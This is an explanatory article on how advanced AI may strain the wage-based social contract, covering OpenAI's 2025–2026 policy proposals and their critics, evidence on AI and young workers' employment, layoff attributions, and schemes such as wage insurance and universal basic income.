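# The economic transition and possible changes to the social contract under advanced AI

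## What did OpenAI say, and which social contract did it mean?

On 6 November 2025 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, published *AI progress and recommendations*, a short statement about where artificial intelligence was heading and what governments and AI developers should do about it. Most of it dealt with safety and regulation, but in one sentence about the economy the company wrote that work would be different, that the economic transition "may be very difficult in some ways", and that possibly "the fundamental socioeconomic contract will have to change".

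OpenAI did not define the social contract, but judging by what it published later, it meant the arrangement in which most people live on wages and taxes on those wages pay for much of public support. The debate about changing this arrangement is mostly American, as are most of the relevant employment data and bills.

The passage around the sentence is optimistic. Just before it, OpenAI predicted that day-to-day life would "still feel surprisingly constant", because habits change slowly even when tools improve. Just after it, OpenAI said that people could live much better than they do today in a world of "widely-distributed abundance". That prediction depends heavily on the abundance being widely distributed. AI can make a country richer without making a particular bookkeeper richer, and most people receive their share of national wealth mainly through their pay.

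OpenAI's statement made five recommendations: shared safety standards among the leading AI companies, public oversight that grows with AI capabilities, a "resilience ecosystem" modelled on cybersecurity, better measurement of AI's effects, and wide access to AI for individuals. None of them concerns income, tax or redistribution. OpenAI mentioned jobs only under measurement, as an example of an effect that has been hard to predict. It called advanced AI a "foundational utility" under access, on a par with electricity, clean water or food. But people pay for electricity and food out of their wages, so access to a utility does not replace an income.

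### Wages, taxes and the labour share

Governments, like households, depend on wages. In the United States, the individual income tax and payroll taxes bring in most federal revenue. Payroll taxes fall only on wages, and they fund Social Security (the public pension) and part of Medicare (health insurance for older people). A worker earning $60,000 a year and their employer each pay half of a $9,180 payroll tax bill, on top of any income tax. If AI takes over the job and the worker doesn't find another, the government loses that revenue. The employer's profit may rise, but the government taxes profits at a different rate and doesn't put the proceeds into Social Security.

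Displacement means losing a job, or the chance to get one, because AI does the work. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* points out that displacement would reduce the number of people paying into Social Security and Medicare, which ageing populations already strain. It would also add to the number of people claiming benefits.

Economists track the overall balance between workers and owners of capital with the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. A fall in the labour share can leave workers richer or poorer. Suppose national income is 100 and workers receive 60. If AI raises national income to 150 and wages to 75, the labour share falls from 60% to 50%, but workers earn a quarter more than before. If wages instead fall to 50, workers are poorer even though national income has risen by half. The first outcome is mainly a problem for the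 tax base (the income, sales or property that a government taxes). In the second, households need money from somewhere other than work. Siddarth and Zaremba add in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, a programme announcement from the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, that a falling labour share may also weaken workers' bargaining power.

Automation takes tasks away from workers, but it does not have to lower wages, because it also makes products cheaper and creates new tasks. Suppose software halves the hours an accountant spends on a tax return. Accountants end up with more work if the lower price more than doubles the number of returns, and less if the increase is smaller. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* gives this as one reason that AI-exposed occupations, where AI can do a large share of the tasks, are not necessarily doomed. Customers may also want to deal with a person, and institutions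 may need a human to hold accountable.

A month before the November statement, OpenAI (2025) used the historical version of this argument in a workforce blueprint, noting that many of today's jobs did not exist a generation ago. That is true, and it is the best reason for calm. But the argument applies to advanced AI only if new tasks appear about as fast as old ones disappear and people remain better or cheaper than AI at the new ones.

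### Why speed matters

OpenAI's November statement described two schools of thought about AI. In the first view, AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, which spreads slowly enough for society to adapt, so conventional policy should work. In the second, superintelligence (AI that outperforms the smartest humans) will develop and spread at an unprecedented speed. OpenAI used this distinction to argue for few new rules for AI at roughly the current level, and for close work with national governments on bioterrorism and self-improving AI if the second view proved right. It did not apply the distinction to wages, although the distinction matters at least as much there.

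If AI is a normal technology, a displaced worker draws unemployment insurance for a while, perhaps retrains, then takes another job and resumes paying payroll taxes. Existing institutions are meant to handle this case, though they often handle it badly. In the fast scenario, many occupations shrink at once, and AI may already do the work that displaced people would have moved into. Unemployment insurance, which runs out after about six months in most US states, assumes that workers will find another job. The social contract clearly comes under strain only in this scenario, because the wages that fund public support fall as the need for support grows. A slow technology could still reduce labour's share of income over decades, but legislatures would have that time to adjust taxes and benefits.

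The economist Marinescu (2025), in *Resilient by Design*, similarly distinguishes a temporary rise in unemployment from a lasting, economy-wide scarcity of jobs. When unemployment is temporary, policy should insure people against lost income and help them move between sectors. The usual concern that generous support discourages work is much weaker if few jobs are available.

### The April 2026 paper

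On 6 April 2026, OpenAI released a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists eleven ideas for the economy and nine for safety and governance. Tax and income, absent in November, were now central. The paper's ideas included a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and a shift of taxation towards capital.

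Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closest to saying which social contract the company meant when he spoke at a launch-day discussion, recorded in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026). Asked how people might share in the gains, he said that capitalism depends on "a certain balance between labor and capital", and that the current system would stop working if the two got far out of balance. He said governments would probably need some way to tax the work that AI does instead of relying on human income. He also allowed that he might be wrong and that no change might be needed.

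The paper's historical model is American. In passages quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI argued that the Progressive Era and the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's programme of the 1930s, "helped modernize the social contract" after electricity, the combustion engine and mass production had changed the economy. Much of the contract that OpenAI thought might have to change was created by the New Deal. Social Security, with its payroll tax, and the federal-state system of unemployment insurance both date from 1935.

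Several of OpenAI's proposals would pass gains to people who keep their jobs, through what it called "efficiency dividends". When AI cuts routine work and operating costs, companies would put some of the savings into pensions, healthcare, and care for children and the elderly, CFO Dive reported. The most concrete proposal is a trial of a 32-hour or four-day week. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*, the trial would have a time limit, pay would not fall, and output and service would hold steady. If the trial worked, the hours saved would become a permanently shorter week, paid time off that workers could bank, or both.

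To produce in 32 hours what used to take 40, each worker has to produce 25% more per hour. A company with a gain of that size could instead keep the five-day week and employ four people where it used to employ five. Output is the same either way, but with the shorter week the company pays five salaries instead of four. That explains why OpenAI wanted incentives for employers, and why the shorter week would do more to prevent displacement than to help anyone already displaced.

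The United States is unusual in that many people get health insurance and retirement savings through their employer. OpenAI proposed portable benefits, meaning that healthcare, pensions and training rights would follow workers from job to job. A family that lost its pay in a layoff would then keep its insurance. Portable benefits would be worth having even if AI displaced nobody, and a speaker at the OpenAI launch event called it "insane" that the country did not already have them.

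Under the safety-net proposal, governments would first make sure that existing programmes, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, work properly at scale. They would then set displacement thresholds in advance. If displacement passed a threshold, extra support in the form of cash, training and wage insurance would start automatically, without a new vote. Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay lost when a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job. According to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*, the extra support would end once conditions stabilised.

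An automatic trigger works only as well as the statistic it uses. National unemployment could stay low while hiring of junior staff in one profession collapsed. Figures for single occupations would show that sooner but fluctuate more. The expiry rule suits a temporary shock, but if jobs stayed scarce, the emergency support would either run indefinitely, which needs permanent funding, or stop while people still needed it. Siddarth and Zaremba acknowledge this general limit in their own foundation's transition measures, which they say are not designed for worlds where the share of income flowing through wages shifts significantly.

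### Self-interest and missing numbers

OpenAI sells the technology whose effects its paper proposes to manage, and it admitted this. The Decoder quotes a warning in the paper that gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". Critics thought the admission did not go far enough. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, says that no party has a greater interest in how the conversation turns out. She still thought the paper was worth taking seriously and agreed that governments are behind.

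Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, was harsher, calling the paper marketing copy in the form of policy. Salvaggio's best evidence is that in 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that included third-party audits and incident reporting, then proposed both measures itself in 2026. This damages OpenAI's credibility on safety but is weaker evidence about its proposals on taxes and benefits. On those, Salvaggio's stronger point is that a public fund invested in AI companies would tie social programmes to the industry's success.

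The complaint about substance is harder to answer. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's key sentence on tax, which suggests "higher taxes on capital gains at the top", more revenue from corporate income, and possibly taxes on automated labour, but gives no rate. Altman had elsewhere suggested an annual levy of 2.5% of large companies' market value to finance a public fund, as Gardels notes, but OpenAI's paper left open how to seed one. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI’s ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’* (2026), Paul Nemitz, a former European Commission official, objects that nothing in these plans binds anyone. He contrasts the voluntary four-day-week trials with the 35-hour week in the German car industry, which rests on binding agreements between unions and employers. The New Deal also imposed legal duties on companies, despite their resistance.

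Soribel Feliz, a former US Senate adviser, made much the same complaint to Goldman. Feliz said that Senate forums had aired these ideas in 2023 and 2024, but that there was still no way to carry them out. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment suspected that the paper served as cover for "regulatory nihilism", because changes this large will not happen unless someone puts political effort into them. Leicht suggested that the industry redirect its lobbying money to the agenda, which would be a fair test of whether OpenAI is serious about it.

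Other critics objected to the proposals' direction rather than their vagueness. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Nicastro's *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI* (2026) welcomed the deregulatory parts and rejected the redistribution. *Welcome to the Machine*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, disputed that the New Deal was a success to copy. The Searchlight Institute wanted more redistribution. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* praised the safety-net idea but warned against limiting help to "industry-specific displacement". An earlier federal programme for workers hurt by trade had restrictive eligibility rules of that sort. Eligibility would be even harder to prove with AI, since laid-off workers can rarely show whether software, a weak economy or a bad manager caused the layoff.

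OpenAI's answer is that its proposals were unfinished. In the cover note to *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company called them "a starting point for discussion" that others should refine, challenge or choose among through the democratic process. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks a company should not dictate tax law, but a legislator still would not know what OpenAI would support once a bill set specific figures.

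### From ideas to grants

OpenAI's follow-up has been modest. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) promised to work with policymakers on portable benefits, tax modernisation, public wealth funds and adaptive safety nets, but it gave no rates and named no bills for any of them. The company was much more specific about frontier safety in the same agenda, where it named three state measures that it supports.

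On 17 August OpenAI announced grants to 14 outside projects, chosen from more than 400 responses. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) puts the total at $1 million in cash, about $71,000 per project on average, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models. Nine projects concern economic opportunity and five concern resilience. A few go straight at the gaps that critics had found:

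- A commission run by the American Enterprise Institute and the Urban Institute will build scenarios of low, moderate and high disruption, and link measurable warning signs to policy responses.
- The Progressive Policy Institute will design benefits that belong to the person rather than the job, with a prototype of "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation changes.
- The Tax Foundation will analyse how AI could shift revenue between wages, profits and capital gains, and compare ways to tax them.
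- The Windfall Trust will expand working groups on public finances, labour markets and welfare in the United States, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Latin America.

Other grants are less directly related to income, including one for organising clinical records in Brazilian public hospitals. The projects run for six months, with results due in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation's programme is far larger, with an initial $250 million to measure AI's economic effects, support workers through the transition, and test longer-term ways to share the gains.

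Meanwhile OpenAI's own emphasis has moved back towards access. Its paper for G20 ministers, *The Participation Economy* (2 September 2026), argues that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step work towards a goal, could let far more people start businesses and take on projects that once required a large organisation. It repeats the April ideas as options that governments may combine or reject. It also warns that entry-level routes into some professions could weaken, and that productivity gains may show up as "more output rather than fewer hours worked". If so, employers will have little reason to adopt the four-day week unless someone pays them to or a union wins it.

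## Has AI put people out of work so far?

AI has not caused unemployment on a scale that shows up in national figures. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down 0.1 percentage points from October. But Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected growth of about 90,000, and that the labour force was about 1 million people smaller than a year earlier.

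The labour force consists of people who have a job and people who are looking for one. American statisticians generally count someone without work as unemployed only if that person has looked for a job in the past four weeks, so the unemployment rate can fall because people give up looking. If five people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed, the rate is 5%. If one of the five stops looking, the rate drops to four out of 99, or 4.0%, although nobody has found work. The labour force shrank by about 178,000 people in November.

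People also leave the labour force for reasons unrelated to AI, such as retirement. Economists disagreed about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought the economy was at or near full employment, with few idle people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and thought the country was stuck in a "low hire, low fire" situation. Investment in AI also created some jobs, helping manufacturers add 13,000. Average hourly pay rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so many people who kept their jobs could buy less with their pay.

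### The gap among young workers

The most detailed evidence that AI may already be reducing employment comes from payroll records. For *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, which handles payroll for more than 26 million American workers. They followed a fixed set of firms that together had 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could plausibly do, split the ranking into five groups, and compared how employment in each group had changed since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

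The study found no economy-wide displacement. Employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

The study's headline figure is that employment of exposed young workers is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. This shortfall includes jobs that were never created as well as jobs that were lost, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young people lost their jobs. Suppose both groups start with 100 jobs, and the less-exposed group grows to 110 while the exposed group falls to 89. The exposed group is now 21 jobs short of 110, which is 19%. That shortfall is made up of 11 jobs lost from the original 100 and 10 that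 were never created.

This fall barely shows in the national figures because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in the closely related sample that Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed groups. An 11% fall among those workers is about half a percent of all jobs in the sample. Even within the age group, growth in less-exposed work offset most of the fall, so total employment fell by only 1.9%.

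Employers mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people. Rates of leaving, whether through layoffs or resignations, fell in both exposed and less-exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no sign that firms are pushing out young people who already have jobs. If displacement includes losing the chance to get a job, though, the people these firms didn't hire may well count as displaced.

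AI's effect on employment seems to depend on how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data on how people in each occupation use Anthropic's model Claude to distinguish handing it whole tasks from working with it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over whole tasks was common, while employment was flat or rising where working with the model was common, especially for experienced workers. One possible explanation is that language models are good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and worse at what people learn over years on the job.

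Pay has barely changed. Base salaries show little difference by age or exposure to AI, although the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs. So far, the harm has fallen on people trying to enter these jobs, while those already in them have kept roughly the same wages.

### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. They call their findings descriptive and raise several problems themselves.

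AI-exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Young workers' employment falls by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the fall to 9 points, which is only weakly significant. It is hard to know which estimate to prefer. The adjustment is right if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but if AI replaces exactly the knowledge that universities teach, it removes part of AI's effect.

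Another problem is that the two sets of occupations were already moving apart before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations did unusually well in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and then lost that advantage. The Harvard economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release, and told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), that remote work was a more likely cause than AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes the same objection about timing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that a simple reversal of the pandemic gains should have stopped there. The relative decline continued for more than three years. By the measure that gives the 19% gap, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

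I find that reply fairly convincing against the rebound, but it does less against remote work, which also outlasted the pandemic.

The New York Fed found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. But in the ADP data, adjusting for remote work only narrows the 18-point gap to about 15 points, and a gap also appears in jobs that nobody can do from home. Other researchers, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that remote work accounts for the pattern. The disagreement seems to come from the data rather than the method, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a very similar method on the ADP records and still found a role for AI exposure.

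The comparison with national surveys is the most worrying. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the sample contains few businesses with fewer than ten employees. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary by the same three economists, traces the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The discrepancy remains unresolved, so the 19% figure, which comes from a large group of mostly established firms, may be too high for the country.

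### Why graduate unemployment has not jumped

If employers have stopped hiring young people for exposed jobs, more recent graduates should be unemployed. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) tests this using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It covers people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree who had left education. It focuses on June, July and August 2026 and compares them with the same months in the four previous years, because graduates' unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

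Unemployment among young graduates did not spike, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed", people who want a job but aren't actively looking. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to the graduate unemployment rate, but this wider measure did not rise significantly in 2026 either. When they compared occupations, they found some evidence linking unemployment to remote work.

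The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. Because those without degrees are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI, the institute doubts that AI caused the rise.

The Budget Lab at Yale, which has tracked the question since 2025, has also found little evidence that AI has put people out of work. According to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people's jobs*, the lab's original study found that the mix of occupations was not changing faster than it did after personal computers and the internet arrived. The latest update, of 14 October 2026, found no connection between the lab's measures of AI use and either employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A Brookings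 review describes another study of household data, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, which found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI.

These results are compatible with a fall in hiring. Suppose a firm has 100 junior analysts and 30 leave or are promoted each year. If it replaces only 19 of them, it ends the year with 89 analysts without having fired anyone. The 11 people it would otherwise have hired may go to graduate school or take work in a shop or a hospital. Payroll data by occupation would show 11 fewer analysts, but the household survey would count those working elsewhere as employed and the students as outside the labour force. If fewer people across the economy also lose or leave their jobs, fewer become unemployed, which partly offsets the effect of slower hiring on unemployment.

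The household survey is also imprecise for this purpose, because the groups are small and the figures fluctuate once researchers divide it by age and occupation. Their failure to find a significant rise rules out a large surge in graduate unemployment, but they could easily have missed a modest one. The unemployment rate also doesn't show whether graduates have worse jobs than they would have had in 2021. Both limits matter for the automatic triggers that OpenAI proposed.

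The payroll evidence doesn't cover freelancers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study of one online labour platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. In other research on freelance work, demand for writing and translation fell sharply while demand for machine learning programming rose by 24%.

### Evidence from other countries

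The pattern in France is much the same, with less hiring and fewer exits. *Generative AI* (2026), a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues for the Banque de France, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Contract terminations were falling too, and firms that reported intensive AI use did not differ significantly from others in total employment. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) found falling employment among career starters in exposed occupations but stable employment overall. The institute's president, Clemens Fuest, saw "no sign so far of broad job losses due to AI".

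The similarity makes purely American explanations, such as a 2022 change in how the United States taxes software development, less likely. It does little to rule out remote work or higher interest rates, which also reached Europe.

A better test is whether firms that adopt AI behave differently from firms that don't, and studies conflict on this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's review of the research cites an American study that finds junior employment falls sharply at firms that adopt AI. It also cites a Danish study that reproduces the overall age pattern but finds it unrelated to whether a firm encourages its staff to use AI, which weakens the case that AI is the cause.

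Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, made the comparison across 41 countries, using 154 million employment records and 1.25 billion job adverts. They inferred from the adverts which companies had adopted generative AI, then looked at those companies' foreign affiliates. The junior share of the workforce fell relative to similar affiliates of other companies, but mainly because senior employment grew. If an office goes from 30 juniors and 70 seniors to 30 juniors and 80 seniors, the junior share drops from 30% to about 27% with no loss of junior jobs, so a fall in the share does not always mean job loss. Total employment, if anything, rose modestly. These results are much milder than the 11% fall in the ADP data.

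### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Many numbers in news stories about AI and jobs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and counts the job cuts that US employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put the November 2026 total at 75,321, up 71% from October. Employers attributed 28% of those cuts to AI and a third to market and economic conditions, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

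Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in 2026 through November, 41% fewer than in the same months of 2025. More than half of the drop came from government, where cuts fell by 92% to 23,794, from an implied total of nearly 300,000 the year before. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in 2025. Cuts attributed to AI reached 142,393, which was 21% of the 2026 total and 160% more than a year earlier, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

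The monthly figures vary too much to measure what AI can do. *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* (Revell, 2026) reports that in May, AI was the most common stated reason for job cuts for the third month in a row. By October it accounted for only about 3% of cuts, and in November the number of cuts attributed to AI rose more than sixteenfold to 20,992. The figures swung because a few large companies announced plans in some months and not in others. Those plans can take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble's plan, announced in November, would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030.

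Companies also have reasons to blame job cuts on AI. Investors may like to hear that a company is becoming more efficient, but will not like to hear that sales are weak or that it hired too many people in 2021. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, calls AI a convenient scapegoat and says that until December 2025 it wasn't good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. Andreessen profits from AI and has his own reasons to deny that it destroys jobs, but companies do have the incentive he describes. Even when a company honestly attributes cuts to AI, this doesn't show that AI has already replaced the workers. The company may instead expect AI to do their work next year, or need the money for data centres.

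Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports advice from Challenger and the labour-data firm Lightcast that a company's plan must name the work that AI changes. An announcement that did this would be better evidence, because outsiders could later check whether the company had rehired for the same tasks. Announcements would still leave out firms' reduced hiring of young people, which accounts for most of the change in the payroll data. When employers attribute job cuts to AI, they probably exaggerate its part in layoffs and leave out its effect on hiring.

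### What the data cannot show about the future

The payroll data end in June 2026, and AI has improved a great deal since the start of the period they cover. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%.

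This does not mean that AI can do 41% of remote jobs, because a freelance project comes with a brief and ends with a delivery, whereas most employees also have to work out what needs doing and deal with colleagues and customers. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates that about ten people with AI could handle much of the analytical work of the council, which then had roughly 35 staff. EconoTimes says he was describing what AI can do, not proposing staff cuts. He considers analysis and writing more exposed to AI than meetings, testimony and persuasion.

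AI executives have misjudged how quickly more capable AI would lead to job losses. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Sam Altman said in 2026 that he had expected more displacement by then (Schneid 2026, cited in Fairlie and Wu).

There are two possible explanations for what Altman noticed. Companies may be slow to reorganise around a technology that became good enough only recently, in which case job losses have only been delayed. Or cheaper work may create enough new demand and new tasks that employers go on needing people. Employment figures up to mid-2026 would look much the same either way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they do not know whether the gap among young workers will grow, level off or reverse.

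Some effects would take years to appear, even if what causes them has already begun. Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, has asked where future senior leaders would come from if junior roles disappeared. A firm that stops training juniors saves money immediately but runs short of experienced staff perhaps a decade later, unless AI can do the senior work by then.

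## What could people receive if wages no longer support them?

Employment data do not yet show whether AI has only delayed job losses or created enough new work to prevent them, so any plan for displaced workers relies partly on guesswork. If these workers will find other jobs, they need temporary income. If AI permanently lowers the demand for human labour, they need an income that doesn't depend on current or past employment. The four main schemes for supporting them suit different outcomes.

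| Scheme | Who receives what | When it could start | Which future it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition insurance | Displaced workers receive part of their lost pay for a limited time | As soon as a worker qualifies | A temporary shock |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Everyone receives the same regular cash payment | As soon as the government can fund it | A lasting fall in demand for labour |
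| Public wealth fund | Citizens receive a share of investment returns | Small payments within years, large ones after decades | A lasting fall, if the fund starts early |
| Compute dividend | Everyone receives a share of AI computing capacity | Once someone sets capacity aside | One in which computing stays scarce and valuable |

### Transition insurance

Insurance is the smallest change from what the United States has now. The country already has unemployment insurance, and until 2022 the federal government also offered wage insurance to some workers aged 50 or over who had lost jobs to foreign trade. If the new job paid less than $50,000 a year, the programme covered half the drop in pay for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $60,000 to $45,000 received $7,500 a year and reached the limit after 16 months.

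Limits like these keep the scheme cheap. If a million people claimed the full $10,000 over two years, the government would spend $5 billion a year. It might recover that money. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) cites American evidence that wage insurance pays for itself by getting enough people back into work, which reduces spending on unemployment benefits and raises income tax receipts. Studies from Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

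The economist Robert Litan has argued for a broader version since 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed covering half of a displaced worker's lost pay, up to $10,000 a year. Payments would stop two years after the worker lost the old job, so people who found new work quickly would collect for longer. In 2026 Litan published a costed plan for workers whose jobs AI disrupts, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*.

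Insurance of this kind is affordable when few people claim at once and most claim only briefly. Suppose 95 out of 100 workers have jobs that pay $100 a day, and the other five receive $50 a day each. Each employed worker has to contribute about $2.60 a day. If only 60 have jobs and 40 claim, the contribution rises to about $33 a day, a third of each worker's pay.

Wage insurance fails sooner, because it pays nothing until the worker finds a new job. If no comparable jobs return, a displaced bookkeeper might find no work and never receive it, or take a much worse-paid job and lose the wage top-up after two years. Monroe (2026) likewise argues in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* that sweeping displacement would call for other policies.

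In October 2026, Ron Wyden and three other Senate Democrats introduced the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which would expand the existing system by guaranteeing at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits in every state. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, which is more than twice the current rate.

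Unemployment insurance doesn't cover many of the people AI may have harmed so far, such as graduates who can't find a first job and so have no previous wage to insure. The Senate bill's jobseeker allowance could help. Anthropic proposes monthly "basic needs relief" that would cover people who can't find a first job after a documented search, but only once unemployment is around 10%.

### Amodei's plan to buy time

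In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei proposes measures ranging from wage insurance to universal basic income, depending on how severe job displacement becomes. He calls lasting displacement undesirable and dangerous, and wants policy to slow it down first. He suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, training grants, and better ways of matching people to jobs. His wage insurance would pay people the whole difference between their old and new salaries, whereas his company's framework mentions only a capped, temporary supplement. Amodei is willing to accept that these measures would make the economy less efficient because he expects AI to raise productivity enough to make up for it.

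When employers are paid to keep staff, some will collect the money for people they never meant to dismiss. Anthropic would limit its proposed tax credits to companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It admits that such credits can prop up unproductive companies and encourage fraud.

Amodei lists UBI last and makes it conditional on AI permanently reducing the demand for labour on a large scale. In that case, he thinks a significant fraction of the labour force will probably need long-term income support. UBI is one way to provide it, and he suggests funding it from taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains.

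Anthropic is more cautious than its chief executive. It lists UBI and AI wealth funds only as options if unemployment exceeds its historical peaks, and says it is not ready to advocate specific policies for that scenario. It also warns that some measures meant for a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting one, because they tie income to employment when jobs are becoming scarce. A government that adopts wage insurance now may therefore have to abandon it later.

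### Universal basic income

The Basic Income Earth Network, an international charity, defines a basic income as a periodic cash payment to every individual, without a means test or work requirement. Unlike insurance, it doesn't depend on past earnings. It suits a temporary shock poorly because most of the money goes to people who still have jobs, and someone who has just lost a $60,000 salary gets back only a fraction of it.

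The United States has about 267 million adults. Paying each of them $1,000 a month would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year, over two-fifths of what the federal government now spends. Yet $12,000 a year is below the federal poverty line for a person living alone.

The $3.2 trillion is the gross cost, and the net cost is much lower because many people would pay for their own UBI in tax. Suppose a country has three adults, who earn nothing, $60,000 and $120,000, and it gives each of them $12,000. A 20% income tax raises the $36,000 needed. The first adult gains $12,000. The second pays $12,000 in tax and gets the same amount back. The third pays $24,000 and gets $12,000 back. The net cost is the $12,000 that moves from the third adult to the first, a third of the gross cost.

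Now suppose AI takes over the second adult's job, and the third, who owns the business, earns $180,000 as a result. The tax still raises $36,000, but the owner pays all of it, and the net transfer doubles to $24,000. So the net cost of a UBI rises when AI replaces workers, which is the situation people propose it for. The country can still afford it if the government can tax the owner's profits as reliably as it taxed the lost wages.

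#### What the cash trials found

Altman helped fund the best-known American test of unconditional cash. The trial began in 2020 with low-income people in Texas and Illinois (Riley, 2026, *AI Titans Work Hard to Discourage Working*). It randomly assigned 1,000 people to receive $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others to receive $50 a month (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). According to Pathways to Work, a US government review of employment research, 58% of the participants had jobs and 57% were parents.

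The cash reduced work somewhat. Vivalt and colleagues report that recipients' income, excluding the payments, was about $2,000 a year lower than the control group's. Recipients were about four percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market and worked one to two hours a week less. They received $11,400 a year more in payments than the control group, so they lost about 18 cents of other income for each extra dollar and were still about $9,400 a year better off.

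Recipients spent more, mainly on everyday goods and services. Younger recipients may have pursued more education, but the study found no significant effect on degrees, and no sign that other productive activities made up for the lost work. Recipients reported greater wellbeing in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

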